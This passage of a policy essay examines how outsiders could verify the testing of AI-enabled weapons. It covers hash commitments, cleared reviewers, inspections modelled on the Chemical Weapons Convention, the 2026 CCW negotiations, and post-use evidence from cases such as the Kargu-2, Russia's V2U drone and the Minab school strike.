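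The Army could start with hash commitments, because they need no treaty, special chip or new mathematics. It could publish a hash of the munition's test records on the day it finishes the trials. If a munition hit a bus two years later, a cleared investigator could use the hash to check whether anyone had rewritten the records since the trials, which would not be possible with a hash published after the accident.

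## Inspectors, allies and agreements between states

Someone has to look at the fictional munition's test scenes and judge whether they suited the places where soldiers will use it, because cryptography can't show this. That person could be an independent expert with a security clearance, a tester from an allied army, or an inspector from an international organisation. These reviewers would differ in how much of the evidence they saw and how freely they could talk about it.

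### Experts who may publish only a conclusion

A government can give an outside expert a security clearance, show them the classified evidence, and let them publish their conclusion but not the evidence itself. For example, a cleared statistician could read the records of all 140 simulated attacks and say publicly whether the trials were adequate for the conditions the Army approved.

The United States has done something similar with nuclear weapons. In 2006, JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on secret technical questions, reviewed research on how the plutonium in warheads ages. The full report stayed secret, but a short public version concluded that most warhead types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. Readers could not check the data, but they knew that the reviewers did not build warheads themselves. Critics of plans for new warheads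 could also cite the result.

Britain offers a precedent that involves software. From 2010, staff with British security clearances examined the source code of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei at a centre in Banbury that Huawei funded. An oversight board led by a senior British cybersecurity official published its conclusions each year. In 2018 and 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security, partly because the centre could not be confident that the code it had examined matched the software running in British networks. The munition's reviewer would have the same worry about whether soldiers receive the version of the recogniser that was reviewed.

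Huawei had to tolerate unwelcome conclusions because it wanted to sell in Britain. The Army is under less pressure, since the government would own the evidence, choose the reviewer, write the question and decide what becomes public. The government can also stop asking for reviews. In 2019 the Pentagon let its contract for managing JASON lapse, and the agency that maintains American warheads hired the group instead.

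It would help if a congressional committee chose the reviewer and the reviewer chose which files to open. The most useful change would be to let the reviewer announce that the Army had refused access to something, without saying what. A legislator could act on that even if every test result stayed secret. But under any terms, a reviewer who found the tests inadequate could not explain why.

### What allies can give each other

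Allies can often go further, because many already have agreements to exchange secrets. In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States ran a joint trial in England in which drones and ground vehicles searched for military targets. According to the British defence ministry, the three countries exchanged AI models and retrained some of them in flight. An ally that receives a working copy of the munition's recogniser can run it on film of its own roads, and would learn more from that than from an American test report.

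The ally's testers might find that the recogniser mistakes a local model of school bus for an armoured vehicle. But governments normally share secrets on condition that the recipient does not pass them on, so the ally's parliament might hear only that its defence ministry was satisfied. A country that relies on American weapons and intelligence may also hesitate to complain.

Sharing test methods is easier than sharing results. If two armies agree on how to count a wrong attack, how many separate vehicles a trial needs and how long to keep test images away from the developers, a pass in one country means roughly the same in the other. But they may also miss the same failures. If both used a method that didn't require testing in snow, for example, neither would discover a system's errors with snow-covered lorries.

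States exchanged legal review procedures at the Sydney meetings. This kind of exchange reveals even less than the others, so it is the easiest to extend to a rival. The rival could learn whether American lawyers have to see error rates broken down by condition, but not what the error rates were or whether a lawyer had objected to them.

### Watching a demonstration

Rival states have sometimes agreed to show each other new weapons. Under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building rules that the United States and Russia both accepted, the first state to deploy a new type of major weapon in the region must demonstrate it to the others within a year. The drafters had tanks, artillery and aircraft in mind, and observers could learn a fair amount about a tank by seeing it up close.

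The observers would learn much less about the munition. If its true error rates equal those in the trials, 3% in open country and 22.5% near villages, a demonstration of ten attacks would have no errors about 74% of the time in open country and about 8% of the time near villages. An army that chose the site would choose open country. The observers would learn more by picking the site themselves on the morning of the demonstration than by seeing twice as many attacks.

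The Army would have a reason to refuse, though. If observers can choose whether to test the munition in a village, in a wood or on a snowy road, they and their government will learn where it performs badly.

### Managed access to a chemical site

International inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, carries out its inspections. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site:

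1. The requesting state names the site and explains its concern. The organisation's 41-member council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and needs a three-quarters majority to do so.
2. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It must let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival.
3. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. This is called managed access. The host may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
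4. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way.
5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours on the site unless both sides agree to more, and then report what they found.

Suppose the site is a hangar that contains a secret aircraft. The host can cover the aircraft with a sheet while inspectors take samples from the drains. The laboratory equipment can be set to report only whether a listed chemical is present, so the inspectors learn nothing about the aircraft's paint or fuel.

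Some of these measures would carry over to the munition better than others.

| Measure in the convention | At the hangar | For the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Covering sensitive equipment | A sheet over the aircraft | Covers over the warhead and radio |
| Logging off computers | Blank screens | No equivalent, since inspectors came to examine the software |
| Limiting what an analysis reports | "Listed chemical present" or "absent" | "Above the agreed error rate" or "below" |
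| Random choice of buildings | Inspectors pick five of twenty | Inspectors pick 300 of 10,000 scenes |
| Admitting only one inspector | One person enters a room | One person watches the village footage |

The hangar's owner can hide the aircraft's design from inspectors because it has no bearing on whether anyone made nerve gas there. With the munition, the secret is largely what inspectors need to learn. Both they and enemies want its error rates, and withholding those would hide the result of the inspection.

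Chemical inspectors also have a list of chemicals to look for, but there is no equivalent list for recognisers. The law of war sets no error rate, so states would have to agree on a standard before an inspector could apply it. Nerve agents and their breakdown products can linger in drains and concrete, whereas an army could replace a recogniser's file within seconds of learning about a visit, well within the 108 hours allowed to the host.

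The convention's record is mixed even for chemicals. Inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile by July 2023, but they relied on states to declare what they had. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so managed access has not really been tested in a dispute between a determined accuser and an unwilling host.

### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

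A state that is complying with an agreement may still refuse an inspection, and so look guilty, because it fears what else the inspectors would learn. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a theory of arms control on this point in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They ask why states so seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though arms races are expensive and both sides would usually do better with an agreement.

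In their account, an agreement needs enough transparency for each side to detect cheating in time to respond. But each side also learns about the other's forces through this transparency, which could help it win a war or tempt it to start one. The inspecting state needs monitoring to reveal some minimum amount, and the inspected state can tolerate only some maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement can satisfy both sides, even if neither intends to cheat.

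They test the idea on three cases: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the most striking case, Iraq had got rid of most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing the inspectors, because the regime feared that the access needed to prove this would also expose it to its enemies. The fear was reasonable. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

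Disclosure about the munition might increase in steps, from a bare "pass" to error rates by condition, then the test scenes, and finally a copy of the recogniser. An ally might be satisfied with the error rates, and the Army might be willing to share them. A rival would have little reason to believe a bare "pass" and would probably want at least some of the scenes, which the Army could not safely show it. On this theory, the checks are most likely to work between allies, which need them least.

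The most direct reply is that a well-designed measurement can show that a rule holds while revealing almost nothing else, as the warhead experiments and zero-knowledge proofs in the previous section try to do. Getting more assurance from each secret revealed could create a workable range of disclosure where none existed. This approach works best for simple rules, so it is less suited to a requirement like "the test scenes must be suitable".

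Mauricio Baker argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that enough preparation could reduce the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. Baker was mainly concerned, though, with AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would have a much harder time with a recogniser that runs on one small processor inside a drone.

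Vaynman's later work is less encouraging. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), she pointed out that new sensors and software help both inspectors and spies. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), she and Tristan Volpe argued that agreements are especially hard to reach when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and the technology is spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Learned image recognition fits both descriptions, and the munition's recogniser could share most of its code with a program that counts lorries in a car park.

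The theory seems right about rivals inspecting each other's test results, but it leaves room for smaller agreements. A state could disclose how many legal reviews it conducts, what kinds of tests it requires and how it handles accidents, with little risk of compromising any weapon. Governments have mostly discussed disclosures of this kind so far, and have not made even these compulsory.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

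The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The declaration is not legally binding. The State Department listed 58 endorsing states in late November 2024, and neither China nor Russia was among them.

Several of its measures concern testing and review:

- States should take steps "such as legal reviews" to make sure that they use military AI lawfully.
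- Senior officials should oversee AI with serious consequences, including weapons.
- States should subject military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing" for well-defined uses throughout its life.
- If a system keeps learning, states should make sure, for example by monitoring it, that critical safety features have not got worse.
- Methods, data sources and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel".

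Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, so the Army would have to change little to comply. The testing measure is still useful because it covers a weapon's whole life and goes beyond Article 36, which doesn't mention testing. A government that endorsed the declaration and then never retested a recogniser after retraining it would break a public promise.

The last measure allows only the state's own defence staff to audit the munition, so it provides no outside check. Endorsing states also say they will release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each decides for itself what is appropriate. The declaration has no inspectors and no procedure for complaints. If a journalist asked an endorsing government how it tests weapons throughout their lives, the government could reply that its testing is rigorous without giving any details.

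### The text that experts agreed in September 2026

The other main effort has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

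The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements a few days later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements define the weapons, confirm that the law of war applies, and require control and human judgment. They also list measures on responsibility and ways to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life. His summary did not mention inspections or the exchange of test results.

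States found it hard to agree on even this much. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair explained the latest changes to the delegates, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed one much-disputed paragraph. Some states would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which had dealt with manufacturing among other things. The chair had also cut another paragraph down to its essence to avoid "interfering in internal matters", a concern that would apply more strongly to international inspectors.

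A third change affects testing. An earlier draft had asked states to ensure an understanding of a weapon's effects. The chair thought that too difficult to guarantee, so the new wording asked them to ensure that the effects *can* be understood. For the munition, the earlier wording might have required the soldier to know about the harvesters at dusk, while the new wording might require only that the information be in a test report the soldier could have read.

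That draft still included legal reviews. Armenia welcomed this and the safeguards on reliability and bias, but would have liked the text to cover the transfer of autonomous weapons to other countries.

The legal status of such provisions was also disputed. The draft discussed in March opened its section on reviews with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, wanted those words deleted because Article 36 already makes weapons reviews a legal duty for states bound by it, and because it wanted the whole section to become law. Turkey, by contrast, was ready to accept the report on the understanding that the elements in the finished text created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

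Treaty supporters were disappointed but did not reject the result. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the text did not reflect all the progress but was enough to start negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

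The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November to decide what to do with the text. Support for a treaty had grown during the year. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, just over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft at the start of the expert group's March session, and more than 70 were ready by the end of that week. Jurist reports that during the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

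Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

Every decision needed consensus, and Russia held up the agenda itself on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account by a writer who favours a treaty, follows the wording through the last night:

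- On Friday afternoon a new proposal called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- Later versions dropped the word "protocol" in favour of "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two in the morning, the text offered to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Russia had reportedly objected to both.

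The expert group has two more years to draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, since the group's earlier mandate did not provide for writing an instrument, but any member can still block the result in 2028.

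### National reviews or a treaty

Russia has made the fullest case that existing law is enough. It told the September meeting that the law of war applies fully to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep human control. It added that such weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States has also resisted binding rules and prefers voluntary ones. According to Varella, it rejected the term "human control" in March and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

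There are decent arguments for relying on national reviews rather than a new treaty. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever software the weapon runs. A national reviewer can see the secret evidence, while a foreign inspector is unlikely to see all of it. And a treaty that nobody can verify would restrain only the states that keep their promises.

Austria replied at the same meeting that leaving the matter to each state risks a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that would undermine the law. The seven states behind the one-year timetable, the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots all want binding rules, but not all of them have asked for inspectors. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, calls more clearly for outside checks, proposing that a treaty include reporting and measures for verification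 and compliance. Gubrud and Altmann's plan for sealed records of attacks is among the few detailed proposals for verifying a treaty.

Much of the debate mixes two disagreements, one about what the rules should be and one about who checks compliance. Even if Russia is right that the law already forbids the munition's attacks on buses, a neighbouring state could not know whether the reviewers had applied that law. A new treaty could also contain excellent rules but leave each government to check its own compliance. The convention's existing protocols have no inspectors, so a new protocol would probably have none unless states made an exception.

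The treaty's supporters therefore have the better argument about the gap, but they have not shown how an inspector would overcome the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. A more realistic first aim might be compulsory reports on review procedures, minimum test methods and serious accidents.

Some states may now look for another forum. Løvold thinks those serious about a treaty will have to, while Russia calls discussions elsewhere counterproductive. Supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did this, negotiating it outside the convention after consensus talks had produced only partial limits. Members of that treaty can send a fact-finding mission to a state suspected of breaking it, even if that state objects. The United States, Russia and China never joined, so no such mission could visit them. If the United States also stayed out of an autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this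 way, the treaty's inspectors would have no right to enter the range where the Army tests its munition.

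## What can be learned from weapons in use

Once an army uses a weapon, some evidence about it gets out whether or not the army agrees. If the US Army used the fictional munition in a war, people on the ground would film it, enemy engineers would collect the pieces, and a UN panel or a court might investigate the deaths. Such evidence can often show what happened in one attack, but it is much less useful for estimating how often the weapon fails or judging whether the tests before fielding were sound.

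| Evidence | The weapon's autonomy | Its errors | Its earlier testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | Whether it had the parts to act alone | Which weapon hit the site, and often which state fired it | Almost nothing |
| Recovered electronics | Which modes exist, if the software survives | How the recogniser handles new pictures, if engineers can copy it | Perhaps a software version and date |
| Strike video | Hints; live pictures from a drone show that its link worked at that moment | What it hit | Whether the place resembles the conditions the state says it tested |
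| Witness accounts | Little, since the operator is usually far away | Who was there and what they were doing | Nothing, unless the witness is a tester |
| Leaks | Orders and settings | Internal counts of mistakes | Test reports, often partial or for an old version |
| UN panels | Whatever their sources can support | Findings about particular attacks | Little, because they can't force states to hand over records |
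| Court records | Whatever a judge makes the parties disclose | The same | Contracts and test reports, unless the government withholds them as state secrets |
| Official inquiries | Logs and interviews with the crew | Causes | The most, if the government publishes them |

Official inquiries can reveal the most. The British inquiry into the Patriot accident, for instance, examined the computer's criteria for classifying targets, which nobody could have learned from the jet's wreckage.

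### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter, made by the Turkish company STM, that dives into its target and explodes. It became famous through two paragraphs in a long report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. The Panel listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons that Turkey had supplied, in breach of the embargo, to forces allied with the Government of National Accord.

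The Panel wrote that during those forces' 2020 offensive against the rival commander Khalifa Haftar, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to their operator.

These sentences establish less than many readers assumed. Because of the "or", readers can't tell which weapon made any particular attack. The second sentence describes how the weapons were set up, but a weapon that doesn't need a link may still have one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the Panel also did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone. An article from The Verge, reprinted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's online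 casebook, says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" as a result of the attacks, but the Panel used that phrase to describe losses of the forces' Pantsir air defence systems.

STM disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous in Libya. According to Just Security, the company says a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's precision strikes from start to finish. But The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* cites STM's description of a drone that uses machine learning to select and engage targets. Both accounts could be accurate if the drone has target-recognition software but STM instructs operators not to let it choose targets. A manufacturer also has reasons to stress autonomy to customers and human control to critics.

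An investigator can't resolve this from the hardware, since an operator can fly the Kargu-2 by hand or let it steer itself by machine vision. Proof that a drone kept flying without a link would not be enough either. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters that could adjust their flight after losing the signal, but Just Security reports that operators had selected the final targets on their screens. The tap and area versions of the munition would leave identical wreckage, because they share an airframe, warhead and recogniser. The investigator would need the settings, the record of the radio link or the orders to the crew.

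### Russia's V2U drone

Ukraine's Defence Intelligence had V2U drones to examine. In June 2025 it said the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", as Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. The drone's computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module, which is powerful enough to run a trained recognition model on board.

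The agency was more cautious when it inferred the reasons for the design from the parts. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, it found only one satellite navigation module and inferred that Russia had "probably" given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. The drone "presumably" navigates by computer vision instead.

Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists the drone's other specifications as a wingspan of 1.2 metres, a payload of up to 3.5 kg, a cruising speed of 60 km/h and a flight time of up to an hour. It also lists a two-way link over LTE mobile phone networks. Wherever there is coverage, an operator could watch the video and perhaps approve the target. The published parts are consistent with a drone that always chooses its own target, one that waits for approval, or one that switches between the two when the link drops.

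Finding the processor in a weapon is only weak evidence that the weapon uses AI. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware, in *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups. When Ukrainian intelligence found one in the S-71, a Russian cruise missile, it said only that the part "may indicate" AI, according to *The DIU detected an Nvidia Jetson Orin in the S-71 "Monochrome"*. Ukrainian intelligence was more definite about the V2U, presumably because it had other evidence, such as recovered software or observed flights.

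Ukraine is at war with Russia and may gain from making Russian weapons sound alarming. But it also has a strong reason to get the details right, because its soldiers have to jam Russian drones or hide from them.

If a drone's memory survived, engineers could run its recogniser on thousands of pictures and measure how often it mistakes a bus for a tank. This would be close to an independent test. The army that ran the test would probably keep the results secret, though, so that its own troops could use them to hide from the drones without Russia learning what to fix.

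### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157.

The mission attributed the strike to Tomahawks, cruise missiles that fly to a location chosen before launch, so the missiles were not machine learning weapons. The strike is relevant because of the Maven Smart System, Pentagon software that combines intelligence data and recommends targets. In Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials say that Maven helped select targets and weapons in the campaign as a whole, but this doesn't show that it selected the school.

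The UN mission has made the only formal public finding. In September it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. The mission called the school clearly identifiable, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). For its whole report on Iran, it interviewed 73 witnesses and studied satellite images and video, but Iran did not let it into the country. Its chair said the findings captured "only part" of the violations (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). The US State Department said it did not find the report credible.

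The United States has not published its inquiry into the strike or officially accepted responsibility for it. However, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

Outsiders had learned this much without official help. By March, The New York Times (2026) had assembled satellite images and verified videos that suggested an American precision strike at about the same time as attacks on a neighbouring naval base. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the research group Airwars spent months compiling the names and ages of the dead from public sources. But none of this material showed why the school was on a target list.

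What the public knows about the cause comes mainly from unnamed people. Yeung's sources blame outdated intelligence. Accounts of AI's role run together several claims that need separate evidence:

- AI software looked at the school and mistook it for a military building. None of these accounts reports this, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.
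- Maven recommended the school because military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Bloomberg attributes this to people involved in the internal review, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
- Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. This also comes from Bloomberg's sources, who added that the software had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

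No published official finding confirms any of these claims. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites other unnamed sources who blame people. This account and Bloomberg's could both be true. If nobody corrected the record, the software passed it on and a hurried officer approved it, then people made the mistakes and the software helped those mistakes lead to the strike.

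Leaked or published test scores would not settle the matter either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These figures are old and measure how well software recognises objects in images. If the sources are right about Minab, the error was in a database, and even perfect image recognition might not have prevented it.

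The official inquiry could resolve much of this. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the report in April, according to lawmakers cited by KEYT, a California broadcaster. Central Command then held on to it. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections (*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). The report does not appear to have been released.

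Central Command has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Without the report, outsiders cannot judge whether these changes address what went wrong.

### Why ten known errors give no error rate

Suppose that the munition has been in service for a year and journalists have documented ten attacks on civilian vehicles. Its error rate, p, depends on the total number of attacks, N, and on the share of wrong attacks that outsiders learn about, s:

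p = 10 / (N × s)

Ten known errors fit all three of these invented cases:

| Attacks (N) | Share of wrong attacks that outsiders see (s) | Wrong attacks in total | Error rate (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 200 | 50% | 20 | 10% |

If the Army had said that fewer than 5 in 100 attacks would hit civilian vehicles, its claim would be true in the top row and false in the other two, but journalists would have the same ten reports in all three.

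Outsiders usually know neither N nor s. Reporters hear about failures more often than successes, because a burning school bus is more newsworthy than one more burning tank on a battlefield, and a munition that lands without finding a target leaves nothing to report. Armies publish videos of successful strikes, but they choose which ones. Incident databases don't supply these numbers either. The OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025) is a single entry for a deployment, regardless of how many drones Russia has flown.

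If outsiders learned only N, the number of attacks, they could sometimes show that a weapon is worse than its government claimed, but rarely that it is as good as claimed. If the Army disclosed that it had made 300 attacks, ten confirmed errors would put the error rate in those attacks at 3.3% or higher, since any undetected errors could only raise it. A weapon with a true rate of 1% would make ten or more errors in 300 independent attacks only about once in a thousand times, so a claim of 1% would look very doubtful. If the Army had made 10,000 attacks, the minimum would be 0.1%, which is consistent with either a very accurate weapon or a very inaccurate one.

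Error rates are harder to calculate when a munition has several modes. Suppose that soldiers chose the target with a tap in 900 attacks, of which one was wrong, and that the munition chose the target itself in another 100, of which nine were wrong. The overall error rate is 1%, but the rate for autonomous attacks is 9%. Anyone who couldn't tell which attacks were autonomous would greatly underestimate the danger of letting the munition choose.

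### Records that would make an incident useful

Suppose the munition destroys a bus in open country, where the Army had approved the weapon's use. With the right records, an investigator could use that attack to check the testers' claims.

| Record | What it would let an investigator check |
|---|---|
| Version of the recogniser and its threshold | Whether the munition ran the software that testers had approved |
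| Mode, state of the radio link and the soldier's commands | Whether a person or the software chose the bus |
| Camera frames, boxes and scores | Whether the recogniser repeats the mistake |
| Search area, time, light and weather | Whether the attack took place in approved conditions |
| The original test scenes and results | Whether testers had tried anything similar |
| Every attack, abort and landing, by mode and conditions | How the error rate in service compares with the rate in tests |

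The investigator would run the saved frames through the same version of the recogniser. If it scored the bus above 0.85 again, the investigator would search the test scenes for similar buses. If there were none, the tests would have a gap. If there were 200, all classified correctly, the error would be harder to explain, and the investigator might look for wrong labels, unrealistically clear pictures or a difference between the munition's camera and the one used in testing. If the soldier had launched near a village against orders, the attack would provide little evidence about the claim for open country, but it would cast doubt on the claim that soldiers keep to the approved conditions.

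The Army would have to save records of correct attacks as well as mistaken ones, or nobody could calculate an error rate. The incident repository in the Senate's defence bill would collect failures and near misses, so it would also need a count of ordinary uses. Sealing each record at the time of the attack, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed for remotely controlled attacks, would make later changes detectable.

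Most of the frames and test scenes would have to stay with cleared investigators. The Army could more easily publish yearly totals for each mode, along with the number of confirmed attacks on civilian vehicles. An enemy might learn from these totals how quickly the Army was using up its munitions, but delaying publication by a year would make that information much less useful.

For Minab, the most useful records would be the date and source of the label on the building, Maven's recommendation as staff saw it, and a log of who checked it and for how long. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Reviewers could use the log to check whether anyone who approved the strike had opened that note.
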